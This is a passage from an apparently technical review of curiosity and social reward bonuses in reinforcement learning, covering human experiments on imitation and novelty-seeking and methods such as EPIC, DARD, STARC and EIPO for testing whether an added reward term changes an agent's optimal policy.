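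The agents with the small bonus could earn the environment reward without watching the peer, because they trained on five kinds of object and could learn by trial and error how each one worked. Ignoring the peer failed only when the researchers tested the agents on a door, which they had never used. None of the three weights produced an agent that could learn to use the door from the demonstration, so the problem lay in the training tasks, which never made such learning necessary, as well as in the choice of weight.

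Other tests in the same collection gave similar results. With a bonus of this kind, agents learned to use the object a peer pointed at in 95.2% of episodes. When the peer pointed at one of two doors instead, the agents succeeded in 45.2% of episodes, about the rate expected from guessing, although they had practised opening a single door. In another test, the agent had to ask for help while making eye contact before the peer would give any hints. An agent with a count bonus succeeded in 97.9% of episodes, far more than one without. The bonus helped agents find a social routine that the task required, but they did not learn what the peer's signals meant in a new setting.

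### Curiosity and coordination in teams

Pan, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Wonder Wins Ways*, use information about other agents to adjust the curiosity bonus itself. Their method, CERMIC, is for teams that share a reward but can't communicate. Each agent estimates what the agents it can see are about to do. These estimates affect how its network compresses its current observation and action, and so which surprises count towards the bonus. The estimates have little effect when they fit poorly with earlier estimates and with the rewards received, as they usually do early in training. CERMIC then adds the bonus to the task reward.

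On the Balance task, a standard algorithm scored 60.3. Adding a curiosity bonus that ignored the other agents' intentions lowered the score to 55.2, while adding CERMIC raised it to 67.3. The gap between the two additions grew with team size. With two agents, each contributed 12.3 with the ordinary bonus and 14.4 with CERMIC. With eight, each contributed 12.1 with the ordinary bonus and 17.3 with CERMIC. This fits Pan and colleagues' explanation that teammates' behaviour keeps distracting an ordinary curious agent.

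CERMIC had the best or joint best score on 12 of the 15 tasks in the comparison, counting the better of its two versions for each task. Some of these leads were tiny, such as 1.57 against 1.56. The agents learned more slowly at first because they had to learn to infer intentions before the inferences were useful.

Because this bonus is simply added to the reward, it can change the optimal policy for as long as it lasts. Pan and colleagues prove that in a simple class of environments with linear dynamics, their ideal bonus stays within a factor of √2 of a standard uncertainty bonus, which fades as the agent collects data. The program can't compute the ideal bonus, so it uses the distance between the agent's compressed representation and a fixed normal distribution instead. The proof doesn't show that this substitute fades.

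Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, add curiosity and social terms together for teams that search a maze for a hidden target. A high-level policy chooses which region each agent should visit next, and an ordinary route planner takes it there. The high-level policy trains on

w₁·(curiosity) + w₂·(coordination) + w₃·(exploration).

The curiosity term rewards choosing regions that border unknown territory. The coordination term rewards keeping a suitable distance from teammates, and the exploration term rewards finding parts of the maze that are new to the whole team. No term rewards finding the target. The agents can also send each other short messages, which they learn to compress.

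The teams found the target in 72.4% of 10,000 random mazes, more often than teams that did not communicate or that broadcast everything. Cutting message capacity from 128 bits per step to 4 lowered their success rate from 73.5% to 64.4%, while the rate for teams that broadcast everything fell from 67.6% to 28.6%.

A policy with no task reward can do well here because searching for a hidden target and covering the maze require almost the same behaviour. If the team already knew where the target was, the same three terms would still lead it to explore the rest of the maze.

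Fang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Performance fell when they disabled communication or removed the module that tracks teammates' positions. That module supplies the distances for the coordination term and helps decide when agents communicate, so removing it affects both. They did not report results with each reward term removed in turn, so it is unclear how much curiosity and coordination each contributed to the success, or whether combining them had an effect that neither would have had alone.

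## Experiments on how people combine reward, imitation and novelty

The designer of an artificial agent writes its reward function, so its terms are known. Psychologists have to infer the equivalent terms in people from their choices. They write down several rules that could have produced those choices and check which rule predicts them best. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) used this method to test whether people treat someone else's choice as if it were a reward.

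### Three models of imitation

The participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols, and each choice won or lost a point. In the first experiment, with 24 people, the better symbol won 70% of the time and the other 30%. In the second, with 44 people, the figures were 60% and 40%. In some rounds, participants also saw another player's choices, with a question mark in place of the result. They believed this player was the person who had come to the laboratory with them, but a computer generated the choices. A skilled demonstrator picked the better symbol 80% of the time and a poor one 20%. (A poor demonstrator who was right 50% of the time would have kept switching, and people might have ignored those choices as erratic.) Everyone in the first experiment saw both demonstrators, while each person in the second saw only one.

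All the models learn from the participant's own results in the same way, by moving the chosen symbol's value Q part of the way towards 1 after a win or −1 after a loss. They differ in what a demonstration changes. In *decision biasing*, it makes the observer more likely to choose the same symbol next but leaves the observer's values alone. In *model-based imitation*, the observer estimates how much the demonstrator values each symbol, and this estimate influences the observer's choices. In *value shaping*, the demonstrated choice counts as a win:

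Q(d) ← Q(d) + α(1 − Q(d)),

where d is the demonstrated symbol and α is the imitation rate. With α = 0.2 and a starting value of 0, three demonstrations raise Q(d) to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488. The better symbol in the first experiment is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per choice on average, so three demonstrations of the worse symbol can lift it above the better symbol's true value. Like a plain bonus for copying, value shaping can therefore change which choice looks best.

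Earlier experiments had always followed one demonstration with one private choice, which made it hard to tell a passing nudge from a lasting change of value. Najar and colleagues let several of either kind follow one another. Suppose that two symbols start with equal values and one demonstration raises the chance of choosing one of them to 60%. Leaving out what the participant learns from their own results, the models then predict:

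| Model | Chance of copying on the next private choice | Chance on the one after that |
|---|---|---|
| Decision biasing | 60% | 50% |
| Model-based imitation | 60% | still above 50% |
| Value shaping | 60% | 60% |

Decision biasing predicted that copying would drop, even in a version that let successive demonstrations add up, but people's choices did not show this drop. The other two models both predicted a lasting effect, and of these, value shaping fit the data better. The result matters beyond this task because, according to *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making*, every such learning model in experiments with interacting groups had used decision biasing.

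When people watched the skilled demonstrator, value shaping was the best model for an estimated 90% of them in the first experiment and nearly all in the second. When they watched the poor one, a model that ignored demonstrations did best. That model also did slightly better across the whole first experiment, in which everyone watched both demonstrators. Najar and colleagues then analysed published data from 302 people who had watched recorded choices by two real players, one who chose correctly about 84% of the time and one who did so about 60% of the time. Value shaping was again the best model, for an estimated 53% of people.

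The participants never saw the demonstrator's results, so Najar and colleagues propose that they judged skill by whether the demonstrator's choices agreed with their own rankings of the symbols. In this model, the imitation rate starts at zero, rises when the demonstrator picks the symbol the observer already ranks highest, and falls otherwise. The model predicted choices better than one with a fixed imitation rate. It also implies that an observer who has ranked the symbols wrongly will trust a poor demonstrator and dismiss a skilled one. Among the 302 participants, those who watched the weaker player imitated less only if the researchers had told them the player's score on an intelligence test.

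The poor demonstrator still influenced people's choices. In the second experiment, watching a poor demonstrator lowered the share of correct choices by 4 percentage points compared with choosing alone, while watching a skilled one raised it by 5. When Najar and colleagues allowed negative imitation rates, value shaping became the best-fitting model for the group with the poor demonstrator, which suggests that some people took a demonstration as a reason to choose the other symbol.

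### Whether a copied choice becomes a reward

These experiments cannot distinguish a change in reward from a change in value. When each choice ends the round, adding reward for an action, raising its value and raising its probability all have the same effect, as Najar and colleagues point out. Their effects differ only in tasks with several steps, where a reward also raises the value of the states that lead to it. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) applies decision biasing and value shaping to such a task, in which simulated agents learn a world model while an expert moves around the same environment. When the researchers tuned the agents' own learning rates together with the social settings, the tuning repeatedly produced low rates that suppressed individual learning, and the agents did poorly in the test. Because the learners are simulated,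 these results do not show which mechanism people use.

*On the origin of the reward function* raises the further objection that participants knew the symbols led to money. Watching someone choose a symbol may therefore have taught them that it paid well, without making the symbol valuable in itself. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) describe an experiment with children aged three to five that comes closer to showing that watching others can create a new reward. Receiving a plastic disc for correct answers improved the children's performance only after they had watched other children receive discs.

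In *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, Mauter and Liljeholm (2026) tested whether agreement with others is itself rewarding. In groups of three real players, 359 people simultaneously chose between two shapes, then saw one another's choices and both payoffs. The payoffs came from the same distribution, so the majority's choice carried no information about which shape would pay more. Even so, people stayed with a losing shape more often when all three players had chosen it than when the other two had chosen the alternative.

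One model explained this by adding a reward for agreement to the money. Another treated only money as a reward and included a separate tendency to copy, with its own learning rate. The copying model predicted choices better in both of the studies by Mauter and Liljeholm. Mauter and Liljeholm also coloured the background of the shapes according to the outcome, because a real reward should make whatever accompanies it more attractive. People who played for themselves came to rate the colours paired with winning money as more pleasant, but agreement had no such effect.

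The colours provide weaker evidence than the choices. Money had only a small effect on the ratings, and no consistent effect when the winnings went to charity, so a modest reward from agreement could have gone unnoticed. The results are also compatible with the value-shaping equation, because an observed choice may raise a number that guides later choices without being enjoyable or worth pursuing for its own sake.

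### Learning how far to trust other people

In value shaping, a demonstration always counts in favour of the demonstrated option. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, propose that people learn from their own rewards whether other people's choices are worth following. The value of an option a is

Q(a) = wₐ·sₐ + w_others·s_others,

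where sₐ describes the option itself, such as its colour, and s_others is the share of other people who chose it. Each result adjusts both weights. If popular options keep paying badly, w_others becomes negative and the learner starts to prefer what few others choose. No reward for copying enters this model. Other people's behaviour is evidence about the environment reward, much as the mentor's movements were for the observers of Price and Boutilier.

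In the first of six experiments, 285 people made 50 choices between two colours, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. For one group, most of the computer-generated players chose the better colour, and for the other group most chose the worse. When two new colours then appeared, 92% of the first group followed the majority on their first choice, compared with 30% of the second. What people had learned about following others also carried over to a different task, in which they estimated the number of items on a screen and could revise their answer after seeing someone else's.

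Across all six experiments, with 1,941 people, the model with learned weights predicted choices better than value shaping or fixed rules for copying. Schultner and colleagues designed the experiments to reveal general lessons about majorities, so value shaping may still fit well where demonstrators are consistently good.

Copying also works less well when the other person wants something different. Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, gave each player in a group of four a separate grid of squares to search. The grids had a correlation of about 0.6, so good squares lay in roughly the same region for everyone, but each player's best square was in a different place. Each player made 14 choices and could see where the others searched and what they earned.

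The *social generalization* model predicted behaviour best. It treats another player's result as a noisy measurement of one's own reward and uses it to estimate the rewards of nearby squares too. After someone else earned a high reward, people became more likely to choose that exact square, and even more likely to choose one next to it. Value shaping explains the exact copying but not the search around it. When Witt and colleagues reduced the correlation between players' rewards to 0.1, a model that ignored the other players fit best.

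Value shaping beats decision biasing when the demonstrator's rewards match the observer's and the options' rewards are unrelated to one another. In simulations of that case, Witt and colleagues found that value shaping did as well as social generalization. It does worse when people can generalize to similar options or have to learn whether others are worth following.

Other experiments suggest that people combine experience and observation differently, so no single model covers everyone. *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* therefore fits five strategies to each participant separately. In *Transmission of social bias through observational learning*, observers learned from both a demonstrator's choices and the feedback that followed, and gave the feedback about twice as much weight. People can also use what they have inferred about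 someone's preferences, as model-based imitation assumes. In *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*, participants learned how much risk another person liked. When that person watched them gamble, they shifted their choices toward what they thought the observer would prefer.

Players in the experiment by Witt and colleagues also combined social information with a curiosity bonus. The model adds a bonus for uncertainty to each square's estimated reward. The fitted weight of this bonus was lower when people could see the others than when they searched alone, and it was also lower in players who relied more on the others. Social information thus seems to have partly replaced exploration, whereas an agent trained on R + w_s·S + w_c·C with fixed weights keeps receiving both the social and curiosity terms in full.

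### Novelty when people are searching for money

Early work on exploration used single choices. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, the best model gave unfamiliar items a higher starting value than familiar ones. This optimism fades as people see the results of their choices, but it can still reduce their reward. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which people chose a new option in more than 40% of trials, even though their experience suggested that it would be rewarded 20% of the time and the familiar alternative 50% of the time.

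A new option is usually also an uncertain one, so tasks with single choices do little to show whether people are drawn to novelty or to uncertainty. In a task with several steps, a person can know exactly where an action leads and still be drawn there because they have seldom visited the place. *Novelty is not surprise* used such a task and found that novelty-seeking predicted behaviour better than random exploration, optimistic starting values, or seeking uncertainty or surprise.

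*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) added a region of random images, similar to the television that trapped curious agents in a maze. Participants moved between images by clicking one of three discs. Six images formed a path to a goal, two were traps, and 50 belonged to the random region, which contained no money. People could enter this region from the fourth image on the path. There, one disc always led back to the path and the other two led to another random image.

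The researchers told participants that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and asked them to reach a goal five times. But the path always ended at the same goal, and its value was set at random for each person. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found 2 francs there, 19 found 3 and 17 found 4. Only those who found less than 4 francs had a reason to look for a better goal.

The 2-franc group explored most, and their searches grew no shorter over the last four episodes. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept returning to the random images. Forgetting the route probably doesn't explain this, because 30 of the 57 could draw the whole path afterwards and each individual link was drawn by at least 75%. Modirshanechi and colleagues had excluded four people who took far more steps than the rest of their group, assuming they were inattentive. Three of them were in the 4-franc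 group, so the published figures may understate how long people explored for no gain.

The researchers compared novelty, surprise and information gain as bonuses, along with a model that had no bonus. In the supplement by Modirshanechi and colleagues, the novelty of an image s is

−log p(s),

where p(s) is roughly how often the person has seen s, as a share of all the images seen so far. Suppose someone has seen each of the six path images 20 times and each of the 50 random images twice, for a total of 220. Using natural logarithms, a path image then has a novelty of about 2.4 and a random image about 4.7. The random images stay attractive because there are so many of them to share the visits.

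Surprise depends instead on how unlikely an image is given the previous image and action. In the random region, surprise stays near −log(1/50), or about 3.9, however long the person explores. Information gain fades once the person has learned that the discs lead to random images.

Novelty predicted people's choices best, overall and within each of the three groups, and information gain came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of actions in the first episode and more than 60% in the fifth. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

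The model calculates one set of values for a person who will pursue only money from then on and another for a person who will pursue only novelty, then adds the two sets to predict the next action. That total need not equal the value of any single plan under a combined reward, so the result does not mean that people maximize a sum of money and novelty. The weights could also differ between the groups, which let the model match how much each group explored. The comparison is therefore more informative about where people went than about how much they explored.

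### From fitted models to brains and artificial agents

Fitting starts with the probability that a model assigns to each choice a person made. If one model gives each of ten choices a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.5, the first makes the whole sequence about six times as likely. Researchers then penalize models for extra parameters, as Najar and colleagues did, or test them on people whose data they did not use for fitting, as Modirshanechi and colleagues did. Both groups also simulated each model and checked that their procedure could identify it. The comparison shows which of the candidate terms best predicts choices in that task, but the best explanation may not be among them. Value shaping, for example, was no longer the best model when researchers added new ones to the comparison.

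A model can predict people's choices even if the brain does not calculate the quantity it uses. The novelty model has 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues regard it more as a summary of thousands of actions than as a theory of thought. Brain scans can add evidence but are hard to interpret. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* linked its novelty bonus to activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to rewards. Mauter and Liljeholm point out that this region also responds to unpleasant events and to the imitation of simple movements, so activity there is not enough by itself to show that something is rewarding.

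The fact that a term fits human behavior well is a poor reason to give it to an artificial agent, because people don't always maximize their reward. Participants in Witt and colleagues' study relied on others less than they should have to maximize their earnings, and those in Modirshanechi and colleagues' study kept exploring a region that contained no money.

The bonus that best fits people's behaviour also varies between experiments. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) list human studies that favour novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress or empowerment (having many options). They suggest that the best-fitting bonus depends on the task. For example, someone looking for a hidden goal has reason to visit new places, but when drawing a map they have more reason to seek out whatever is still uncertain.

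Gruaz and colleagues then tested six bonuses on simulated agents in many kinds of environment. Information gain was usually best for finding every state and learning an accurate model, and novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. Agents that sought a mixture of the two came close to the best result on all three measures and also did well at collecting rewards from the environment.

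## Ways to test whether an added term has changed the policy

A bonus that performs well on average across many environments can still change the optimal policy in the one a designer cares about. If that environment is small and its rules are known, the designer can check for a change by solving it with the environment reward and with the shaped reward, then comparing the optimal policies.

### Solving a small world exactly

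The standard method is value iteration. The program starts with a guess at the value of each state. For each action, it adds the reward to γ times the value of the next state, then replaces the guess with the highest total. It repeats this until the values stop changing. An action is optimal if no other action in that state has a higher value. The designer lists the optimal actions in every state under the environment reward and under the shaped reward, then compares the lists. To find the regret, the designer computes how much environment reward the optimal policy for the shaped reward would earn.

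In the watch-or-go example, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 10 at the goal, the results are:

| Bonus for watching | Optimal for environment reward | Optimal for shaped reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | go | go | 0 |
| 1.0 | go | go or watch | between 0 and 10 |
| 1.2 | go | watch | 10 |

The middle row shows why we compare whole sets of optimal actions. A program that returns a single optimal policy might happen to return "go" at b = 1, and the designer would miss that watching forever has become equally good. In larger worlds, the sets can also differ only in states the agent never reaches from its usual starting point, and the regret from that point is then zero.

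The state has to include everything the bonus depends on. If the bonus is 1.2/n on the nth step of watching, the state must include n. Including such counts quickly becomes impractical. For example, if each of 100 squares can have a visit count from 0 to 9, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of counts.

### Comparing two paths

A second test compares the added term's discounted totals on two paths of equal length with the same start and end states. Potential-based shaping gives both paths the same total, because the intermediate potentials cancel and leave only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the totals differ, the added term isn't potential-based. This test requires neither the environment reward nor a solution to the task.

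We can apply this test to the watch-or-go agent by treating the goal as a state where the agent stays forever without reward. The agent can then get from A to the goal in two steps by watching and then going, or by going and then staying. The plain bonus of 1.2 for watching adds 1.2 to the first path and 0 to the second, so it fails the test. The potential-based term with Φ(A) = −12 and Φ(goal) = 0 gives 1.2 for watching, 12 for going and 0 for staying at the goal. It adds 1.2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12 to the first path and 12 to the second, so it passes.

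The plain bonus of 0.6 also fails the path test, with totals of 0.6 and 0, although going is still the optimal action. A failed test therefore shows that the term lacks the general guarantee, but not that the optimal policy has changed in this particular world.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, explain the test by comparing potential-based shaping with a gradient in physics. The energy needed to lift a weight against gravity depends on the heights at the two ends, not on the route between them. The potential corresponds to height, the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is its gradient, and the discounted return is the sum along the route. They prove that if a bounded term has the same discounted sum along all infinite paths from each state, it must be the gradient of some potential.

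Jenner and colleagues also make a failed test more informative than the 1999 theorem does. That theorem allows for environments in which the agent can jump between any two states, but a designer often knows enough to rule some of these out, for example that the agent moves on a grid whose walls are in unknown places. They assume that wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. They prove that a term that isn't potential-based will then change the optimal policy for some environment reward in some world that fits what the designer knows.

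Checking every pair of paths is impossible in most environments, but checking pairs of two-step paths can be enough. This works if, after any two different moves out of the same state, the agent can reach a common state with one more move on each path. If two corridors lead away from the start and never meet, there are no pairs to compare, and even a large bonus for choosing the left corridor will pass the test. For methods such as PBIM and GRM, which cancel a bonus later in the episode, the designer can instead check that the discounted added rewards sum to zero over each complete episode.

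### Planning twice in a frozen world model

When the environment is too large to solve, a learned world model allows a similar comparison. The designer freezes the model and runs the planner from the same starting states, once with the environment reward and once with the shaped reward. Both runs use the same model, so differences in training data can't explain any difference between the plans. If the planner relies on a value function trained on the shaped reward, as TD-MPC2 would, the designer must train another on the environment reward. Planners that sample action sequences at random, such as PETS, can produce different plans even with the same reward, so the designer should measure how often that happens.

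The comparison can mislead the designer if the model predicts rewards inaccurately. Suppose the bonus for watching is 1.2, which makes watching forever worth 12, and the model predicts a reward of 15 at the goal instead of 10. Both plans go to the goal, so the designer misses a real change. If the bonus is 0.6, watching forever is worth 6. If the model predicts a goal reward of 5, the plan with the bonus watches forever, and the designer sees a change that wouldn't happen in the real environment.

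If a curiosity bonus depends on the model, freezing the model also stops the bonus from shrinking, which can distort the test. With the bonus of 1.2/n, freezing everything before the first step fixes the bonus at 1.2. The agent then plans to watch forever, with a regret of 10, although the optimal policy for the shrinking bonus has a regret of 1. Freezing after the first step fixes the bonus at 0.6, and the test finds no change. Repeating the comparison at several points in training reduces the risk of overstating the change or missing it. It would be better to let the bonus shrink during the imagined run, but this is much easier for visit counts than for disagreement among neural networks.

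### EPIC: a distance that ignores shaping

One can also compare the two reward functions without planning or training a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) does this with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes any potential-based part before comparing the functions. Subtracting one function directly from the other wouldn't show whether the optimal policy has changed, because a potential-based term can change every reward without changing which policies are optimal.

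The first step replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently. If a potential has lowered the rewards for leaving s, subtracting their average puts this back. The average for leaving s′ corrects for the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last average removes any constant. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two sets of standardized rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

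D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are exactly opposed. Multiplying one reward function by a positive number does not change the distance.

In the watch-or-go example, if the two states are equally likely and the impossible move from the goal back to A is included with a reward of 0, the average reward is 5 for moves that start at A, 0 for moves that start at the goal, and 2.5 overall. Watching then has a standardized reward of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 − 0.9 × 2.5 = −2.75. The standardized reward is 2.75 for going, 2.25 for moving from the goal to A, and −2.25 for staying at the goal. The potential-based term with Φ(A) = −12 leaves all four numbers the same, so its distance from the environment reward is 0. Raising the plain bonus from 0.6 to 1.2 doubles the distance from about 0.06 to about 0.12, but raises the regret from 0 to 10.

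Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those that the two optimal policies would make, and it grows as the coverage gets worse. For the bonus of 1.2, this comes to more than 90 even with K at its minimum of 1, although no policy in this world can have a regret above 10. A small distance can therefore be reassuring when the bound is small enough to matter, but a large bound does not mean that the regret is large.

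The bound has the advantage of applying to other environments with the same states and actions. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions on a 3 × 3 grid that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, only one of them makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile. Training agents on the grid without slipping would suggest that the two reward functions are equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

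### A rare reward that EPIC can miss

EPIC depends on which transitions the designer includes. To show this, Gleave and colleagues made a maze reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Agents trained on Mirage averaged −30.4 in true reward, compared with −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward.

With transitions from random movements, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 for another learned reward that produced good agents. With an expert's transitions, the distance was almost zero because the expert never went near the spot. With a mixture of the two, some runs went around the wall and then wandered, and the distance rose to 0.397. A curiosity bonus is often largest in places that an ordinary policy seldom visits, so a designer who tests the bonus on that policy's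 data could also underestimate its effect.

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) describe a related difficulty. EPIC averages rewards over all combinations of a state, an action and a next state, but recorded data have no rewards for most of them. A 10 × 10 grid, for example, has at least 10,000 combinations, of which an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. Nyanhongo et al. propose a distance with additional averages to compensate for the missing rewards.

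### DARD: using a transition model

A learned reward or bonus network will return a number for an impossible transition, but nothing in its training makes that number meaningful. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw the next states from a transition model. Their measure, called DARD, uses

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

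where S′ is a state that the model predicts after s, and S″ is one that it predicts after s′. The correlation step is the same as in EPIC. The final average can still include a few impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′ and not S′, but they are usually close to possible ones.

One test, in a task with bouncing balls, used a reward that was correct for every possible transition and random for impossible ones, so any policy would earn the same under it as under the correct reward. EPIC gave a distance of 0.642 between the two rewards, while DARD gave 0. In a robot-arm task, agents trained on two learned rewards scored 82.3 and 32.8. Using transitions from random actions, EPIC rated the worse reward as slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the better one. DARD correctly rated the better reward as closer, at 0.050 compared with 0.064.

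Replacing the exact transition model with a learned one made little difference in most tests. The exception was the robot arm test that used an expert's transitions, where errors in the learned model made the reward functions look more alike than they were. This matters for model-based agents because the agent's own world model is the obvious one to use.

DARD has trouble when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because it then compares mostly noise. In a maze with short time steps, it gave a distance of 0.195 for a learned reward, while EPIC gave 0.015. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. They don't prove a bound on regret.

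### STARC: distances tied to regret in one environment

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances for a known environment. One version chooses any fixed policy π, computes its value function V and replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the next states that can follow action a. This removes potential-based shaping. It also removes changes that leave the expected reward of an action the same, such as paying more for a lucky outcome and less for an unlucky one. The program then divides the results by their overall size and measures how far apart the two lists are.

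For the watch-or-go agent, let π be the policy that always goes, so that V(A) = 10. Going then has a standardized reward of 0, and watching has b − 10 + 0.9 × 10 = b − 1. This is −1 for the environment reward, −0.4 with a bonus of 0.6, and 0.2 with a bonus of 1.2. Dividing by the overall size leaves only the sign. The reward with the 0.6 bonus therefore has a distance of 0 from the environment reward, and the reward with the 1.2 bonus has the greatest possible distance, which agrees with the exact test. EPIC gave intermediate distances because it doesn't use the transition probabilities and has to cover environments with different ones.

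A distance of zero means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order, so they have the same optimal policies. A distance above zero may mean only that the added term has changed the order of some bad policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any given environment, the worst-case regret lies between two constant multiples of the distance, with regret measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. This worst case is taken over all switches from one policy to another that the shaped reward ranks at least as high, so it can be much worse than a switch to the shaped reward's optimal policy.

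In a comparison of 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for distances measured with EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. Using different measures of size and distance within STARC raised its correlation to 0.873.

Nyanhongo and colleagues had to estimate STARC from samples in a robot-arm task with continuous movements. A potential-shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, weaker target and 1.38 for a random reward. The order was right, but a designer couldn't have used the 0.90 estimate to confirm that the shaping was harmless. They add that estimating a value function can take about as much computing as learning a policy, which direct reward comparisons were meant to avoid.

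### Scoring trained agents

Most researchers test an added term by training agents with and without it and comparing their environment rewards. The designer should leave the bonus out of the score. If the agent plans at every step, the planner should also ignore the bonus during scoring. A lower score for the agent trained with the term could mean that the term changed the optimal policy or that the agent failed to learn.

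Scoring two policies under both the environment reward and the shaped reward can separate a failure of optimization from a fault in the shaped reward. Suppose the trained agent watches forever, and a comparison policy goes straight to the goal. With a bonus of 0.6, the agent earns a shaped return of 6 and the comparison policy earns 10, so the agent has failed to optimize its own reward. With a bonus of 1.2, the agent earns 12 and the comparison policy still earns 10, so the fault is in the shaped reward, which favors watching. This second result establishes a change in the optimal policy only if the comparison policy is optimal for the environment reward. If the comparison policy is merely good, the result shows only that the two rewards rank these two policies differently.

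The designer should also vary the weight of each term. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with RND in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. On the 5 × 5 version of DoorKey, agents without a bonus solved the task in 99.8% of episodes. Agents with RND solved it in 100% of episodes at a weight of 0.01, 14.8% at 0.1 and 4.5% at 0.5. A test at 0.1 alone would have suggested that RND was unsuitable for the task. On the 8 × 8 version, agents reached the goal in less than 1% of episodes at all three weights. The scores don't show whether the larger weights changed the optimal policy or only slowed learning.

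Varying one weight at a time can miss a harmful combination. In the watch-or-go example, the social and curiosity terms of 0.6 are harmful only together. Removing one term at a time from the full sum would reveal the problem here, but in general the designer has to try the combinations. With five weights for each term, including zero, and ten training runs per setting, trying every combination takes 250 runs, compared with 90 for varying one weight while the other is zero.

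### Removing the bonus late in training

Another option is to set the bonus to zero near the end of training and let the agent continue. If its environment reward then rises, the bonus was probably lowering its performance. If the reward stays the same, the agent may already have been doing the task well, or it may be stuck.

Suppose a Q-learning agent has learned that watching is worth 12 with the bonus and that going to the goal is worth 10. If the designer removes the bonus and continues training with a learning rate of 0.1, each step of watching lowers the estimate for watching by 1%. After 19 steps it falls below 10 and the agent goes to the goal, so a test that stopped after 10 steps would make the agent look stuck. If the agent had never tried going and its estimate for going was still 0, watching would keep the higher estimate however long training continued, and the agent could reach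 the goal only through a random action. If the agent trains on stored experience, the designer must also remove the bonus from the old rewards.

A fall in the environment reward when the bonus is faded out, as Forbes and colleagues saw in Montezuma's Revenge, is just as hard to interpret. It shows that the agents still depended on the bonus for some part of learning or exploration, but it doesn't show which policy was optimal with the bonus on.

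### Training with a constraint on the environment reward

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) builds the comparison into training. Its method, EIPO, looks for the policy with the highest shaped return among those that earn as much environment reward as possible. This objective lets curiosity affect the choice only between policies that are equally good at the task.

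Nobody knows the highest possible environment return in advance, so the program trains two policies. One learns from the environment reward alone, and the other learns from

(1 + α)R + C,

where R is the environment reward, C is the curiosity bonus and α is an adjustable weight. The policies take turns collecting the data from which the other learns, and the method limits how far their choices can differ. After each stage of training the second policy, the program adds to α a small multiple of the difference between their environment returns. When the curious policy is behind, the environment reward gains weight. When the curious policy is ahead, curiosity gains weight.

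In the watch-or-go example with a bonus of 1.2, suppose α starts at 0 and the multiple is 0.01. The policy trained on the environment reward goes to the goal and earns 10, while the curious policy watches and earns 0, so α rises by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 after each stage. After three stages, the curious policy would get 1.3 × 10 = 13 for going and 12 for watching, so it goes to the goal. Both policies now earn the same environment reward, so α stops rising.

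Chen and colleagues used RND as the bonus. Adding it at a fixed weight worked much better than no bonus in Montezuma's Revenge and much worse in James Bond. EIPO matched the better of these two approaches in each game, and its gains were consistent across 61 Atari games.

A designer can also use the difference between the two policies' returns as a warning that curiosity and the task conflict. But the difference is relative to the best policy the program has found, so if neither policy has ever reached the goal, both earn 0 and α doesn't change, even if the bonus makes watching optimal.

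### Asking people to rank behaviour

The tests so far assume that the environment reward describes the task correctly. People can check this assumption by looking at which behaviour the reward favours. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues set out sanity checks for reward functions, such as whether the reward ranks pairs of drives as a person would, how great a risk of crashing an agent would accept to maximise it, and whether an agent could exploit a loophole in it.

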